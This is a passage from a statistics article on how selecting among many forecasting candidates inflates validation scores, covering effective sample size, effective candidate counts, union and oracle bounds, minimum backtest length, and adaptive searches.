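The datasets are tables of separate cases, not time series, and the median test set for classification had 6,000 rows. Shared noise should also cancel in forecasting, but the effect sizes may differ, because a forecaster often has only a hundred validation periods and neighbouring periods resemble each other.

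### When losses are autocorrelated

A forecaster who misses badly this month often misses badly next month too, for the same reason. The second miss then adds little information. For n losses with variance σ² and correlation $\rho_h$ between losses h periods apart, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{h}{n}\right)\rho_h\right]$$

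With first-order autocorrelation, the correlation fades geometrically, $\rho_h = \rho^h$. For large n the sum approaches ρ/(1 − ρ), so the bracket becomes (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The *effective sample size* is the number of independent losses that would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With an autocorrelation of 0.5, 100 periods provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. With an autocorrelation of 0.8, they provide about as much as 11. At 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of √3, which in the running example raises the expected optimism of the 50 similar candidates from 0.07 to about 0.12.

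That last step assumes that the differences between the candidates' losses are as autocorrelated as the losses themselves, which may not be true. If a long recession makes every candidate's losses high for a year, the losses are strongly autocorrelated, but the effect cancels when the forecaster compares candidates. The forecaster should therefore estimate ρ from the loss differences when judging the choice of model, and from the winner's own losses when judging its reported score. Both estimates are rough. With 100 periods and a true ρ of 0.5, the estimate can easily come out at 0.4 or 0.6, which gives an effective sample size of 43 or 25.

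The effective number of observations also depends on the loss function. If forecast errors are normal with autocorrelation 0.5, their squares have autocorrelation 0.25, and 100 periods of squared errors give as precise an estimate of the average loss as 60 independent periods would.

Errors in forecasts made several steps ahead can be dependent even when the model is perfect. Suppose a forecaster predicts a random walk every month, each time 12 months ahead. The January and February errors are each the sum of 12 monthly shocks, 11 of which are the same. Squared errors j months apart then have correlation (1 − j/12)². With these correlations, the variance formula gives a variance about 8 times as large, so 100 overlapping forecasts carry about as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones. For long horizons of H steps, the factor is about 2H/3. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time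 Series Forecasting* (Xue, 2026) accordingly uses the effective sample size instead of the number of forecasts in the formula for selection bias.

### Changes of regime

The effective sample size corrects for dependence that fades with time. If the whole validation period falls under one set of conditions, such as low interest rates or a particular mix of power stations, every loss shares the effect of those conditions. The correlation then doesn't fade, however far apart the periods are. With the same correlation ρ between all pairs of losses, the formula becomes

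$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.05, a hundred periods are worth 17 and a thousand are worth fewer than 20. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how much information professional esports matches lose when organisers shorten them. It was calibrated on contests of 12 to 15 rounds, and the paper warns that nothing in its data shows whether rounds fifty apart are correlated like neighbouring ones. A forecaster with a single regime has a worse problem, since ρ cannot be estimated at all without data from several regimes.

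Even a forecaster who knew ρ could not tell which candidate will forecast well in the next regime. Xue trained 96 configurations of four model designs on an artificial series whose components moved together at first and later stopped doing so. The correlation between a configuration's rank before the change and its rank afterwards was 0.08, so the validation scores barely predicted which configurations would do well after the change. Choosing from all 96 instead of 16 improved the winning validation score, but the winner's error after the change rose slightly, from 0.606 to 0.633.

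Xue repeated the experiment on hourly German electricity prices from 2012 to 2017, a period when wind and solar output rose sharply. The correlation between a price and the price 24 hours earlier fell from 0.70 to 0.51, which hurt models that relied on it. The configuration with the best validation score had a squared error of 0.284 before the change and 0.399 after it. A longer validation period from the same early years would have estimated the earlier error more precisely.

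### Counting the effective candidates

The *effective number of candidates* is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same optimism as the actual pool. Common estimates of this number differ widely, so substituting one for K in the formula calls for caution.

The simplest method is to cluster candidates whose losses are nearly identical and count the clusters. The count depends on how similar two candidates must be to share a cluster, and it ignores differences within a cluster.

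Other methods use the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between the candidates' losses. Eigenvalues describe how the pool's variation divides among independent directions. K independent candidates give K eigenvalues of 1, while K exact copies give one eigenvalue of K and the rest zero. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, uses the participation ratio:

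$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Geneticists, who test many correlated genetic variants at once, have developed several alternative formulas, and *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* compares some of them. One uses the variance of the eigenvalues. Another, by Li and Ji, counts 1 for each eigenvalue of at least 1 and adds the fractional part of every eigenvalue. A third, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, is $K/(1+(K-1)r)$, the equal-correlation formula above with candidates in place of periods.

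For 50 equally good, equally correlated candidates, the right answer follows from s√(1 − r) $m_K$, so the formulas are easy to check in this case.

| Method, for 50 candidates | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number that gives the correct optimism | 11 | 4 | just under 2 |
| Kish | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Participation ratio | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Li and Ji | 26 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Variance of eigenvalues | 38 | 19 | 5.8 |

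None of them is right, because each was designed for a different purpose. Kish's formula describes how much the average of correlated quantities varies, not their maximum. The genetic formulas are for setting strict significance thresholds. Correlated scores seldom reach such extremes together, so at those thresholds they behave more like independent scores. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that Li and Ji's formula agreed well with simulations for that purpose. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* describes a way to test whether any single effective number exists. If one does, the smallest p-values from many random reshufflings of the data must follow a particular distribution, so a poor fit rules it out.

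In Nikolopoulos's simulations of 500 worthless trading strategies, the participation ratio predicted the best result to within 4% when the strategies formed tight clusters of near-copies. When all 500 formed one loose cluster with a correlation of 0.6, the ratio gave an effective count of 2.8 candidates, and the best result was almost twice the prediction. This happens because the ratio can never exceed 1/r² when every pair has the same correlation r, while the best score keeps improving as the pool grows.

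The same problem occurred with real learners. Nikolopoulos searched 400 candidates of several kinds on pure noise and recorded the absolute value of the winner's t-statistic. For a single worthless candidate, that value averages about 0.8. The last column compares each result with those for independent candidates.

| 400 candidates on pure noise | Participation ratio | Average best t-statistic | Independent candidates with a similar best |
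|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated signals | 400 | 3.21 | 400 |
| Settings of XGBoost, a boosted-tree learner | 2.9 | 2.56 | about 55 |
| Trend-following rules | 5.9 | 2.19 | about 20 |
| Settings of the elastic net, a linear learner | 1.7 | 1.82 | about 9 |

The ratio even ranks two searches in the wrong order. By this measure, the XGBoost search is narrower than the trend-following one, although luck improved the best XGBoost result by more. Nikolopoulos attributes this to trading rules, which turn predictions into buy and sell signals at a threshold, so two nearly equal predictions can fall on opposite sides of it. A forecaster should therefore compute correlations from the losses after any rounding or cut-offs, rather than from the raw predictions.

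The matrix is also hard to estimate when there are more candidates than periods. With 500 independent candidates and 250 periods, the ordinary estimate of the ratio was too low by 334. Pulling the estimated correlations towards zero removed nearly all of this error, but the test was easy because the true correlations were zero.

*Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) shows how far the methods diverge when language models propose the candidates. Each search produced about 100 trading strategies, many of them near-copies of earlier ones. Kish's formula gave 10 to 32 effective candidates, an eigenvalue measure gave 6 to 8, and a count of distinct hypotheses gave 22 to 44. The disagreement matters less than these ranges suggest because $m_K$ grows slowly, from 1.27 for 6 candidates to 2.20 for 44.

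A worse mistake is to correct for similarity twice. Gençay's acceptance threshold multiplies the spread of the scores within the pool by a factor for the number of candidates. If the candidates are equally good and equally correlated, that spread is s√(1 − r), which already accounts for their similarity, so the factor should use the full count K. Gençay uses the full count for a different reason, that a search could exploit an effective count. Adding mediocre near-copies narrows the spread and would also lower an effective count. Both effects lower the threshold, so a strategy could pass just because the search had produced filler. Even with the full count, adding 30 such copies lowered the threshold by a median of 0.18, measured as the annualised ratio of a strategy's average return to its variability.

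The bootstrap does not require an effective number. The forecaster draws blocks of consecutive periods at random, with replacement, until they fill a new validation period, then rescores every candidate on it. Subtracting each new score from the candidate's original score leaves only the difference due to luck, and the largest improvement in the pool is one simulated value of the optimism. The average over a thousand repetitions estimates how much better the winner would look by luck if all the candidates were equally good. Using the same blocks for every candidate preserves the correlation between candidates, and keeping consecutive periods together preserves most of the autocorrelation. Bootstrap tests against a reference forecast use the correlation in the same way. The method is weaker when data are short, because 100 periods contain only about eight separate blocks of 12.

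### New learners and new settings

Adding a different learner usually adds more luck than adding another setting of an old one. In the running example, 50 settings with a correlation of 0.95 produce an optimism of 0.07, while just three candidates from different learners, with a correlation of 0.5, produce 0.08. The same dissimilarity allows a new learner to be truly better, so this is no reason to leave it out.

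Searching over many settings can add very little optimism when the settings vary one smooth quantity. In *Excess Optimism*, Tibshirani and Rosset (2016) studied a learner that shrinks its estimates towards zero by an adjustable amount. They chose the amount with the lowest estimated error, using a formula that is unbiased for any fixed setting. Although there are infinitely many settings, this choice adds at most 4σ² to the optimism summed over all observations, where σ² is the noise variance. With 100 observations, that is at most 0.04σ² per observation. If the settings add predictors in a fixed order and none of the predictors matters, the limit is 20σ², however many predictors there are. If the search may instead use any subset of 50 unrelated, useless predictors, they cite a rough calculation by Leo Breiman that gives 42σ².

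*A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"* (2021) corrected an error in that paper and found that its main conclusions about choosing predictors still hold. The results assume independent noise of known variance, so the exact limits don't carry over to validation scores on a time series, but the reason behind them does. On a fine grid, neighbouring settings give almost the same forecasts, so another setting between them adds almost no luck to the best score. The equal-correlation formula doesn't account for this because it gives every new setting the same amount of independent noise.

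In Nikolopoulos's experiments, the elastic net's best result levelled off as the grid grew, but XGBoost's kept rising, from 2.16 with 50 settings to 2.56 with 400. Mania and colleagues drew neural-network designs from a single search, and by the earlier calculation these were no more correlated than ImageNet classifiers from many different families. The type of learner is therefore only a rough guide to how much luck a new candidate adds. The correlation between the candidate's losses and those of the existing pool is a better guide.

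## How many candidates a validation set can support

Expected optimism depends on how good and how similar the candidates are, which a forecaster doesn't know before scoring them. A simple bound that doesn't require this information holds for any pool of K candidates, and a forecaster can invert it to find how many candidates a given amount of data supports.

### A bound for a pool fixed in advance

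Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1, as when a forecast of the direction of change scores 1 if wrong and 0 if right. Suppose also that each candidate's n validation losses are independent, and that the forecaster fixed and trained all K candidates before looking at the validation data.

For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score misses the true expected loss by ε or more:

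$$P(|V_k - L_k| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. This is the union bound. Applied to all K candidates, it gives

$$P(|V_k - L_k| \ge \varepsilon \ \text{for some } k) \le 2K\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives

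$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/d)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 − d, every score in the pool is within ε of its true value. The winner's optimism is then at most ε. Selection loss is at most 2ε, because it cannot exceed the winner's optimism minus the oracle's. In the worst case, the winner's score is ε too low and the oracle's is ε too high.

With 1,000 observations and d = 0.05, ε is 0.062 for 50 candidates and 0.078 for 5,000. A pool a hundred times larger therefore widens the margin by only about a quarter. Solving for K instead gives the number of candidates that keeps every score within a chosen margin:

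$$K \le \frac{d}{2}\exp(2n\varepsilon^2)$$

For a margin of 0.05, the bound allows 3 candidates with 1,000 observations, about 550 with 2,000, and about 12 million with 4,000. Every 460 additional observations multiply the number of candidates allowed by ten. Below about 740 observations, the bound does not allow even one candidate, because a single score may be off by more than 0.05.

### Why the amount of data matters more than the pool

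These numbers are conservative. Hoeffding's inequality holds even for the most variable losses possible between 0 and 1, which have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the actual standard deviation is 0.1, a normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.010 for 50 candidates and 1,000 observations, not 0.062. The union bound also ignores similarity between candidates, and the step to 2ε assumes the worst case, in which the winner's validation loss is ε too low and the oracle's is ε too high. A forecaster who compares 5,000 candidates where the bound allows 550 may therefore still choose well.

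The bound is still a good guide to the relative importance of data and pool size, because the exact result for equally good, independent candidates has nearly the same form. In that case, expected optimism is σ$m_K$/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single loss and $m_K$ grows roughly like √(2 ln K). Going from 50 to 5,000 candidates raises expected optimism by about 63%, and offsetting the increase takes about 2.7 times as much data. The bound gives a smaller increase, which 1.6 times as much data would offset.

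The same calculation gives wide margins for short series. With 100 observations, the margin is 0.195 for 50 candidates and 0.136 for a single one. A forecaster who discarded 49 of the 50 candidates before seeing their results still could not guarantee the remaining model's loss to within 0.13.

### Oracle inequalities and the super learner

The union bound requires every score to be accurate, including those of candidates too poor to win. Choosing well requires less. Van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle inequalities for multi-fold cross validation*, proved a sharper result for the rule that picks the candidate with the lowest cross-validated loss. Statisticians call this rule the *discrete super learner*. (The full super learner combines the candidates with weights.)

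Their result concerns *excess loss*, $R_k = L_k - L^*$, where $L^*$ is the loss of the best possible forecast from the same inputs. Subtracting $L^*$ removes the noise that nobody could predict. For squared error, with forecasts bounded by M and noise whose tails thin out exponentially,

$$E[R_w] \le (1+2a)\,\min_k E[R_k] + \frac{C M^2}{a}\cdot\frac{\log(1+K)}{n}$$

for any a between 0 and 1, where C is a constant that does not depend on K or n. A bound of this kind, which compares the chosen candidate with the best in the pool, is an *oracle inequality*. The last term is the remainder, the price of having to choose from data.

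The remainder shrinks like 1/n, while the earlier margin shrinks like 1/√n, because a forecast close to the best possible one has nearly the same losses, and the difference between their scores contains little noise. For a candidate with excess loss R, the variance of that difference is roughly proportional to R/n. The luckiest of K such candidates gains about √(R (log K)/n), but needs to gain about R to overtake a nearly perfect oracle, so it can win only if R is no larger than about (log K)/n. Much worse candidates have noisier scores, but the noise is unlikely to be large enough to make up for their higher expected loss.

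The fast rate does not always hold. If a is zero, so that nothing multiplies the oracle's excess loss, the remainder is again of order √(log K/n). Van der Vaart and colleagues also show that for yes-or-no predictions, the fast rate requires outcome probabilities that are seldom close to one half. That condition is doubtful, for example, when forecasting whether a share price will rise.

Because the remainder depends on the logarithm of K, the pool can grow as a power of n. If K = n², log K is 2 log n, and the remainder still goes to zero. With 1,000 observations, going from 50 candidates to a million raises log(1 + K) from 3.9 to 13.8. Valdes, Interian and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Conditional Super Learner* that forecasters can use cross-validation more aggressively than people once thought, and that with a pool of this kind the rule is asymptotically equivalent to the oracle.

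"Asymptotically equivalent" means that the ratio of the two excess losses approaches 1 as the data grow. That requires the remainder to shrink faster than the oracle's excess loss, which it doesn't always do. *The state learner* (Munch and Gerds, 2024) derives the rates for a super learner that predicts the time until a medical event. If the best candidate's error shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the chosen candidate's error shrinks at the same rate. If some candidate's error shrinks like 1/n, as it can when a simple model has exactly the right form, the chosen candidate's error is only guaranteed to shrink like log n/n. The error added by choosing may then exceed the best candidate's error.

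An asymptotic statement also leaves out the constants, which can be very large. Munch and Gerds give theirs, and with five folds, a time horizon of one unit, 50 candidates and 1,000 patients, the remainder is at least 15.7, although the error it bounds can never exceed 2. Reducing the remainder to 0.1 would take about 157,000 patients. The formula shows how the error from choosing grows with K, but someone with 1,000 patients cannot use it to decide how many candidates to try.

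The guarantee also does not cover how much the winning score overstates the model's performance, or how good the candidates are. If every candidate is poor, the oracle is poor too, and a model that matches it will still forecast poorly.

The inequality also does not account for similarity between candidates. Van der Vaart and colleagues consider choosing which of D quantities to treat as zero. There are $2^D$ subsets to try, and their version of the bound has a remainder of order D²/n, which makes it useless unless n is much larger than D². Methods designed for this problem do better because they use the relationships between the subsets. In principle, the error added by selection need not grow with the size of the pool, which is consistent with the levelling-off that Tibshirani and Rosset found for a single smooth setting.

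### Choosing as the data arrive

These inequalities assume independent observations. A version for time series uses rolling-origin evaluation, which moves forward one period at a time. At each step, the forecaster uses the candidate with the lowest average loss so far. *Personalized Online Machine Learning* (2021) points out that this choice can switch from one learner to another as data accumulate or the series changes.

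Autocorrelated losses do less damage here than one might expect. Each loss is the sum of what someone who knew the past would have expected and a surprise. The surprises average zero given the past, even when the losses themselves are strongly autocorrelated. Sums of such surprises are called martingales, and they obey inequalities much like those for independent data. *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance with Network and Temporal Dependence* (2022) relies on a martingale inequality to argue that the sequential rule matches the oracle in the long run. For losses between 0 and 1, even the union bound carries over with the same ε, provided that this average replaces the true expected loss:

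$$\bar L_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} E[\,\ell_{k,t} \mid \text{data before } t\,]$$

where $\ell_{k,t}$ is candidate k's loss in period t. The replacement changes the meaning of the guarantee. $\bar L_k$ describes how well a candidate could have expected to do in the validation periods that actually occurred. If those periods were all calm, it is the expected loss in calm periods.

In *One-step ahead sequential Super Learning from short times series*, Ecoto, Bibaut and Chambaz (2021) proved an oracle inequality for this rule, assuming bounded losses and a best prediction rule that stays the same over time. At best, the remainder after t periods is of order log(K log t)/t. Their application was the cost of natural disasters in France, where there are few time steps but many observations at each one. To make use of those observations, a second version of the inequality includes the ratio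 of the number of parallel series to one plus the largest number of others on which any series directly depends. In the fast-rate case with 20 periods, the second version improves on the first only if that ratio is above about 47,000.

*Quantile Super Learning for independent and online settings* (Susmann and Chambaz, 2023) adapts the method to forecasts of quantiles, such as the level that solar radiation has a 10% chance of falling below. It lets *a* shrink as data accumulate, which removes the factor in front of the oracle's excess loss but makes the remainder shrink more slowly. The paper states a remainder of order log log t/√t for a pool that grows polynomially with t. However, its proof gives log(K log t)/√t, which is of order log log t/√t for a pool of fixed size but log t/√t for one that grows polynomially.

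Susmann and Chambaz tested their method on day-ahead forecasts of solar radiation at 1 p.m. at seven sites in the United States. They used six candidates, including quantile regression, gradient boosting and a neural network, with 50 runs of a weather model as inputs. They trained the candidates on data from 2017 to 2019, then retrained them every day through 2020. They used a weighted combination of the candidates instead of a single winner, and compared their way of updating the weights with two others. Theirs had the lowest loss, or tied for it, in 30 of 49 site-quantile pairs.

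This result is encouraging for the method but is weak evidence about selection. The comparison omits the individual candidates' losses, so readers cannot compute the selection loss, and a pool of six does not test a guarantee for large pools.

### The minimum backtest length

In finance, the best-known limit on pool size is far smaller. A *backtest* simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. The usual score is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a risk-free asset divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns, scaled to one year. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) asked how long a backtest must be for a high Sharpe ratio to be meaningful.

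They assume that all K strategies are worthless and independent. The estimated Sharpe ratio of each, from y years of data, is then approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√y. The best of them has an expected ratio of $m_K/\sqrt{y}$, by the same reasoning as for the best validation score. Setting this equal to a threshold S and solving for y gives the *minimum backtest length*:

$$y = \left(\frac{m_K}{S}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln K}{S^2}$$

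For S = 1, they calculate that five years of data allow at most 45 configurations and two years allow 7. The 45 comes from an approximation to $m_K$; the exact multiplier gives 48. The simpler bound on the right, which they offer as easier to remember, would allow only 12 for five years. With ten years of data, the exact limit is about 760.

Five years of daily returns give about 1,260 observations. With that many, an oracle inequality would allow n² candidates, or about 1.6 million, while this rule allows only 45. The limit is lower because the effect is small, not because the mathematics is stricter. An annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 corresponds to an average daily return of only 0.063 standard deviations. For an effect that small, the union bound would not allow even one candidate with 1,260 observations. More frequent data would not help, because when the true Sharpe ratio is zero, the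 standard deviation of its annualized estimate depends on the number of years and not on the number of returns per year.

The rule also protects against mistaking a worthless candidate for a good one. If all the strategies are worthless, choosing among 45 million of them causes no selection loss, but a pool that large makes the best one look worth buying. A forecaster faces the same danger when no candidate beats the reference forecast. Let g be the smallest improvement over the reference worth having, measured in standard deviations of the per-period difference in loss. The validation data then need at least $(m_K/g)^2$ independent periods to keep the expected best apparent improvement of a worthless pool below g.

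| Smallest worthwhile improvement, in standard deviations per period | Periods for 50 candidates | Periods for 5,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 130 | 340 |
| 0.063 (a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, from daily data) | 1,300 | 3,400 |

Whether a validation set can support a pool of candidates depends far more on the size of the improvements than on the number of candidates. It can more easily support 5,000 candidates when improvements are large than 50 when they are tiny.

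Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. They write that a researcher who tries more than 45 configurations is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1. With exactly 45, the chance is about 44%, because the rule limits the average of the best result, not how often that result reaches 1. Keeping the chance below 5% would allow only four configurations. Bailey and colleagues leave a direct estimate of the probability of backtest overfitting to separate work.

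Assuming that candidates are independent overstates how much luck can raise the best score when many of them are near-copies. In one published example, 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule were tested on about four years of random prices, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The best of 8,800 independent strategies would average about 1.9, while a best score of 1.27 would be expected from about 110. The figure of 110 is rough because it comes from a single simulated series, but most of the 8,800 versions were clearly near-copies. Because the prices were random, no version had any real skill, yet a standard test that ignored the search put the chance that the best version was worthless at less than 1%.

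### Dependent losses, heavy tails and a changing world

When losses are autocorrelated and the target is the long-run expected loss, a rough correction is to replace n with the effective sample size. At an autocorrelation of 0.5, 1,000 periods count as 333, and the margin for 50 candidates grows from 0.062 to 0.107. There are rigorous results for dependent data, but they may not apply to the loss a forecaster cares about. For example, *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) measures a rule's loss on a new observation that is independent of the sample. According to the paper, the expected loss given the observed history would be more attractive for time series. A forecaster at the end of a recession, for instance, needs the expected loss for the next month given that history, rather than for a month drawn at random from all of history.

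Heavy tails do more damage. Squared errors have no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them. Exponentially thin tails are enough to keep the dependence on K logarithmic, but van der Vaart and colleagues note that under weaker conditions the logarithm gives way to a power of K. If a forecaster knows only that the losses have variance σ², Chebyshev's inequality and the union bound give

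$$\varepsilon = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{K}{nd}}$$

With σ = 0.5, n = 1,000 and d = 0.05, the margin is 0.5 for 50 candidates and 5 for 5,000. The larger pool makes the margin ten times as wide, compared with a quarter wider in the earlier calculation. This is a worst case, like the limit Viakhirev and colleagues proved for the winner's bias, and the margin for real losses will usually be smaller.

Scoring by absolute error avoids much of the problem. The difference between two candidates' absolute errors cannot exceed the difference between their forecasts, however extreme the outcome, so a single outlier cannot decide the comparison. Van der Vaart and colleagues obtain a remainder of order (log K)/n for this loss without assuming thin tails, as long as the forecasts are bounded and the noise is well behaved near its median. Capping squared errors has a similar effect, but the forecaster then chooses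 a model that does well apart from its largest misses, which may be the ones that matter.

No validation set is large enough to make up for conditions that change abruptly after the model is chosen, as in Xue's experiment. Slow change is easier to handle. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) proves that using validation data to choose how much recent history to calibrate prediction intervals on performs about as well as knowing the best amount. The proof assumes that the candidate intervals are fixed before validation begins.

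Under some kinds of change, good past performance predicts poor future performance. Susmann and Chambaz point out that the sequential super learner is the same procedure as Follow the Leader, which can fail badly when an adversary picks the data. Suppose two candidates take turns making large errors, and each takes the lead just before its bad period. A forecaster who always uses the leader then makes a large error every time, while either candidate alone would make one only half the time. Strict alternation is artificial, but Bailey and colleagues found a milder reversal in simulated strategies whose cumulative profit kept drifting back to a fixed level. Those that did best in the first half of the data tended to do worst in the second.

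### Candidates proposed after seeing scores

All the bounds for a fixed pool require that the validation data not influence which candidates enter it. A grid of settings meets this condition, and so does random search, because it draws each setting without using earlier scores. A program that proposes new settings near the best ones so far violates it, as does an analyst who adds another predictor after seeing the results.

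To see how this breaks the bound, suppose that 500 candidates predict the direction of change by tossing a coin, and that the forecaster scores them on 1,000 observations. The best will have an error rate of about 45%. The forecaster then uses the scores to build one more candidate, reversing the predictions of every coin-tosser that was wrong more than half the time and taking a majority vote of all 500. Each vote now matches the validation outcomes slightly more often than chance, so the majority vote has an error rate of only about 29%. On new data it is still wrong half the time, so its score is off by 21 points. If the forecaster had fixed 501 candidates in advance, all their scores would have been within 7 points of their true error rates with 95% probability.

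The union bound still holds if it covers every candidate that the search *could* have proposed, whatever the scores. The number of such candidates depends on how much information from the validation data the search uses. Below, each search tries 50 candidates on 1,000 observations, with d = 0.05.

| How the search proposes its 50 candidates | Candidates the bound must cover | Margin ε |
|---|---|---|
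| All in advance | 50 | 0.062 |
| Five rounds of ten, using only which candidate won each earlier round | 111,110 | 0.087 |
| One at a time, using only whether each earlier candidate beat the reference | about 10¹⁵ | 0.138 |

In the last case, the number of possible candidates doubles with every step, so its logarithm grows in proportion to K and the margin grows like √K. The margin would be 0.42 with 500 steps, compared with 0.070 for a fixed pool of 500. If the search uses the exact scores, there may be no useful limit on the number of possible candidates.

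Working in a few large rounds therefore widens the margin much less than working one candidate at a time. Reusing the whole validation set in every round can also give a smaller margin than giving each round its own data. Splitting the 1,000 observations among the five rounds would make each round's candidates independent of the data used to score them, but each score would rest on only 200 observations, and the margin would be 0.138 instead of 0.087.

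The structure of a search can also limit the damage. The forward search described earlier fits 1,810 models, but it could end at any of about 7 × 10²⁰ combinations of up to 20 of its 100 predictors. Covering all of those combinations takes less than five times as much data as covering 1,810 fixed candidates with the same margin. The count holds only if the list of possible predictors is complete before the search starts, so that the forecaster can't invent new ones after seeing the scores.

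## Whether a larger pool makes the chosen forecaster worse

The bounds in the previous section limit how far a score can be from the truth. Someone who only wants good forecasts cares more about the winner's true loss and whether it rises or falls as the pool grows. A new candidate changes the choice only if it takes the lead. A larger pool therefore does harm, on average, when the newcomers that take the lead have a higher true loss than the candidates they displace.

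### When the score misleads but the choice improves

Suppose that the candidates' true losses vary normally around an average μ with standard deviation τ. Each score misses its true loss by an independent normal error with standard deviation s, the same for every candidate. A score can then beat the pool's average through quality or through luck. The scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + τ²), so the winner's score lies an expected $m_K\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$ below μ. With normal variables, the real part of any such lead averages a share τ²/(s² + τ²) of it, however large the lead. Splitting the winner's lead in that proportion gives

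$$E[\mu - L_w] = \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}\,m_K, \qquad E[\text{optimism}] = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}\,m_K$$

The left-hand formula gives the winner's true gain over an average candidate, and the right-hand one is the formula Hu and Tang use for optimism. Both contain $m_K$, so the true gain and the optimism both grow with the pool.

In the running example, the average true loss is 1.00 and a score has a standard error of 0.141. If the candidates also differ in quality, with τ = 0.10, the expected values are:

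| Pool size K | Winning score | Winner's true loss | Oracle's true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Increasing the pool from 10 to 10,000 candidates lowers the winner's true loss by 0.13, even though optimism and selection loss both grow to two and a half times their size. Those two measures alone therefore can't show whether a larger pool makes the chosen forecaster worse. The gains do diminish, and the last tenfold increase in the pool lowers the true loss by less than 0.04.

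The true losses don't have to be normal for this to hold. If all the candidates come from the same source and their scores have the same independent normal noise, a lower score never implies a higher expected true loss. A larger pool produces lower winning scores, so the winner's expected true loss cannot rise. It can stop falling, because no model can forecast the unpredictable part of a series, and once the pool contains nearly perfect candidates, adding more can improve the winner only slightly.

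### When weak candidates displace a good one

The candidates in a real pool often don't all come from the same source. An analyst may start with one or two methods that have a good record on similar series, then add hundreds of settings of a less proven method.

Suppose that one sound candidate has a true loss of 1.00 and a score with a standard error of 0.02. The forecaster adds weak candidates that all have a true loss of 1.10 and noisier scores, with a standard error of 0.05, and then picks the lowest score. If the noise is independent, the results are:

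| Weak candidates added | Expected best score among them | Chance that the sound candidate wins | Winner's expected true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 97% | 1.003 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 75% | 1.025 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 35% | 1.065 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 9% | 1.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | under 1% | 1.099 |

Adding 200 weak candidates to the pool lowers the reported error from about 1.00 to about 0.96 but raises the actual error from 1.00 to about 1.09.

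The damage depends on how noisy the weak candidates' scores are. If every score had a standard error of 0.02, the lowest of the 200 weak scores would average 1.05 and the sound candidate would win 98% of the time. If every score had a standard error of 0.05, the sound candidate would win 25% of the time, which is more than the 9% in the table. A precise score is a handicap when the lowest score wins, because it rarely falls far below its expected value.

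The sound candidate wins more often when the weak candidates are similar to each other. If the 200 weak candidates are settings of a single learner and their scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, their best score averages 1.06 instead of 0.96, and the sound candidate wins about 86% of the time. The sound candidate is therefore more likely to lose to a pool of dissimilar, mediocre learners than to an equally large grid of settings for one mediocre learner.

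Some models' scores are noisier than others' for ordinary reasons. A forecaster might score a fast model from 600 origins but a slow neural network from 100, which makes the network's standard error about two and a half times as large if the losses are equally variable. Some models also occasionally make very large errors, so their average loss over any short period depends heavily on whether the period includes one.

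To see exactly why unequal noise matters, suppose that the forecaster knows μ, τ and the standard error $s_k$ of each score. With normal qualities and noise, the best estimate of a candidate's true loss pulls its score towards the average:

$$E[L_k \mid V_k] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_k^2}\,(V_k-\mu)$$

When every $s_k$ is the same, this moves all the scores by the same proportion, so the lowest score remains the best choice. When the standard errors differ, the order can change. With μ = 1.10 and τ = 0.05, a score of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.02 gives an estimate of 1.01. A score of 0.96 with a standard error of 0.05 gives 1.03, so the candidate with the worse score is the better choice. Among the 201 candidates, choosing by this estimate instead of the raw score would raise the sound candidate's chance of winning from 9% to about 81%. The large pool does harm mainly because choosing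 by raw score gives noisy and precise scores equal weight.

### Ng's case for a higher validation error

In *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation Data*, Ng (1997) concluded that when a large set of hypotheses is scored on validation data partly corrupted by noise, a hypothesis with a higher validation error can be a better choice than the one with the lowest.

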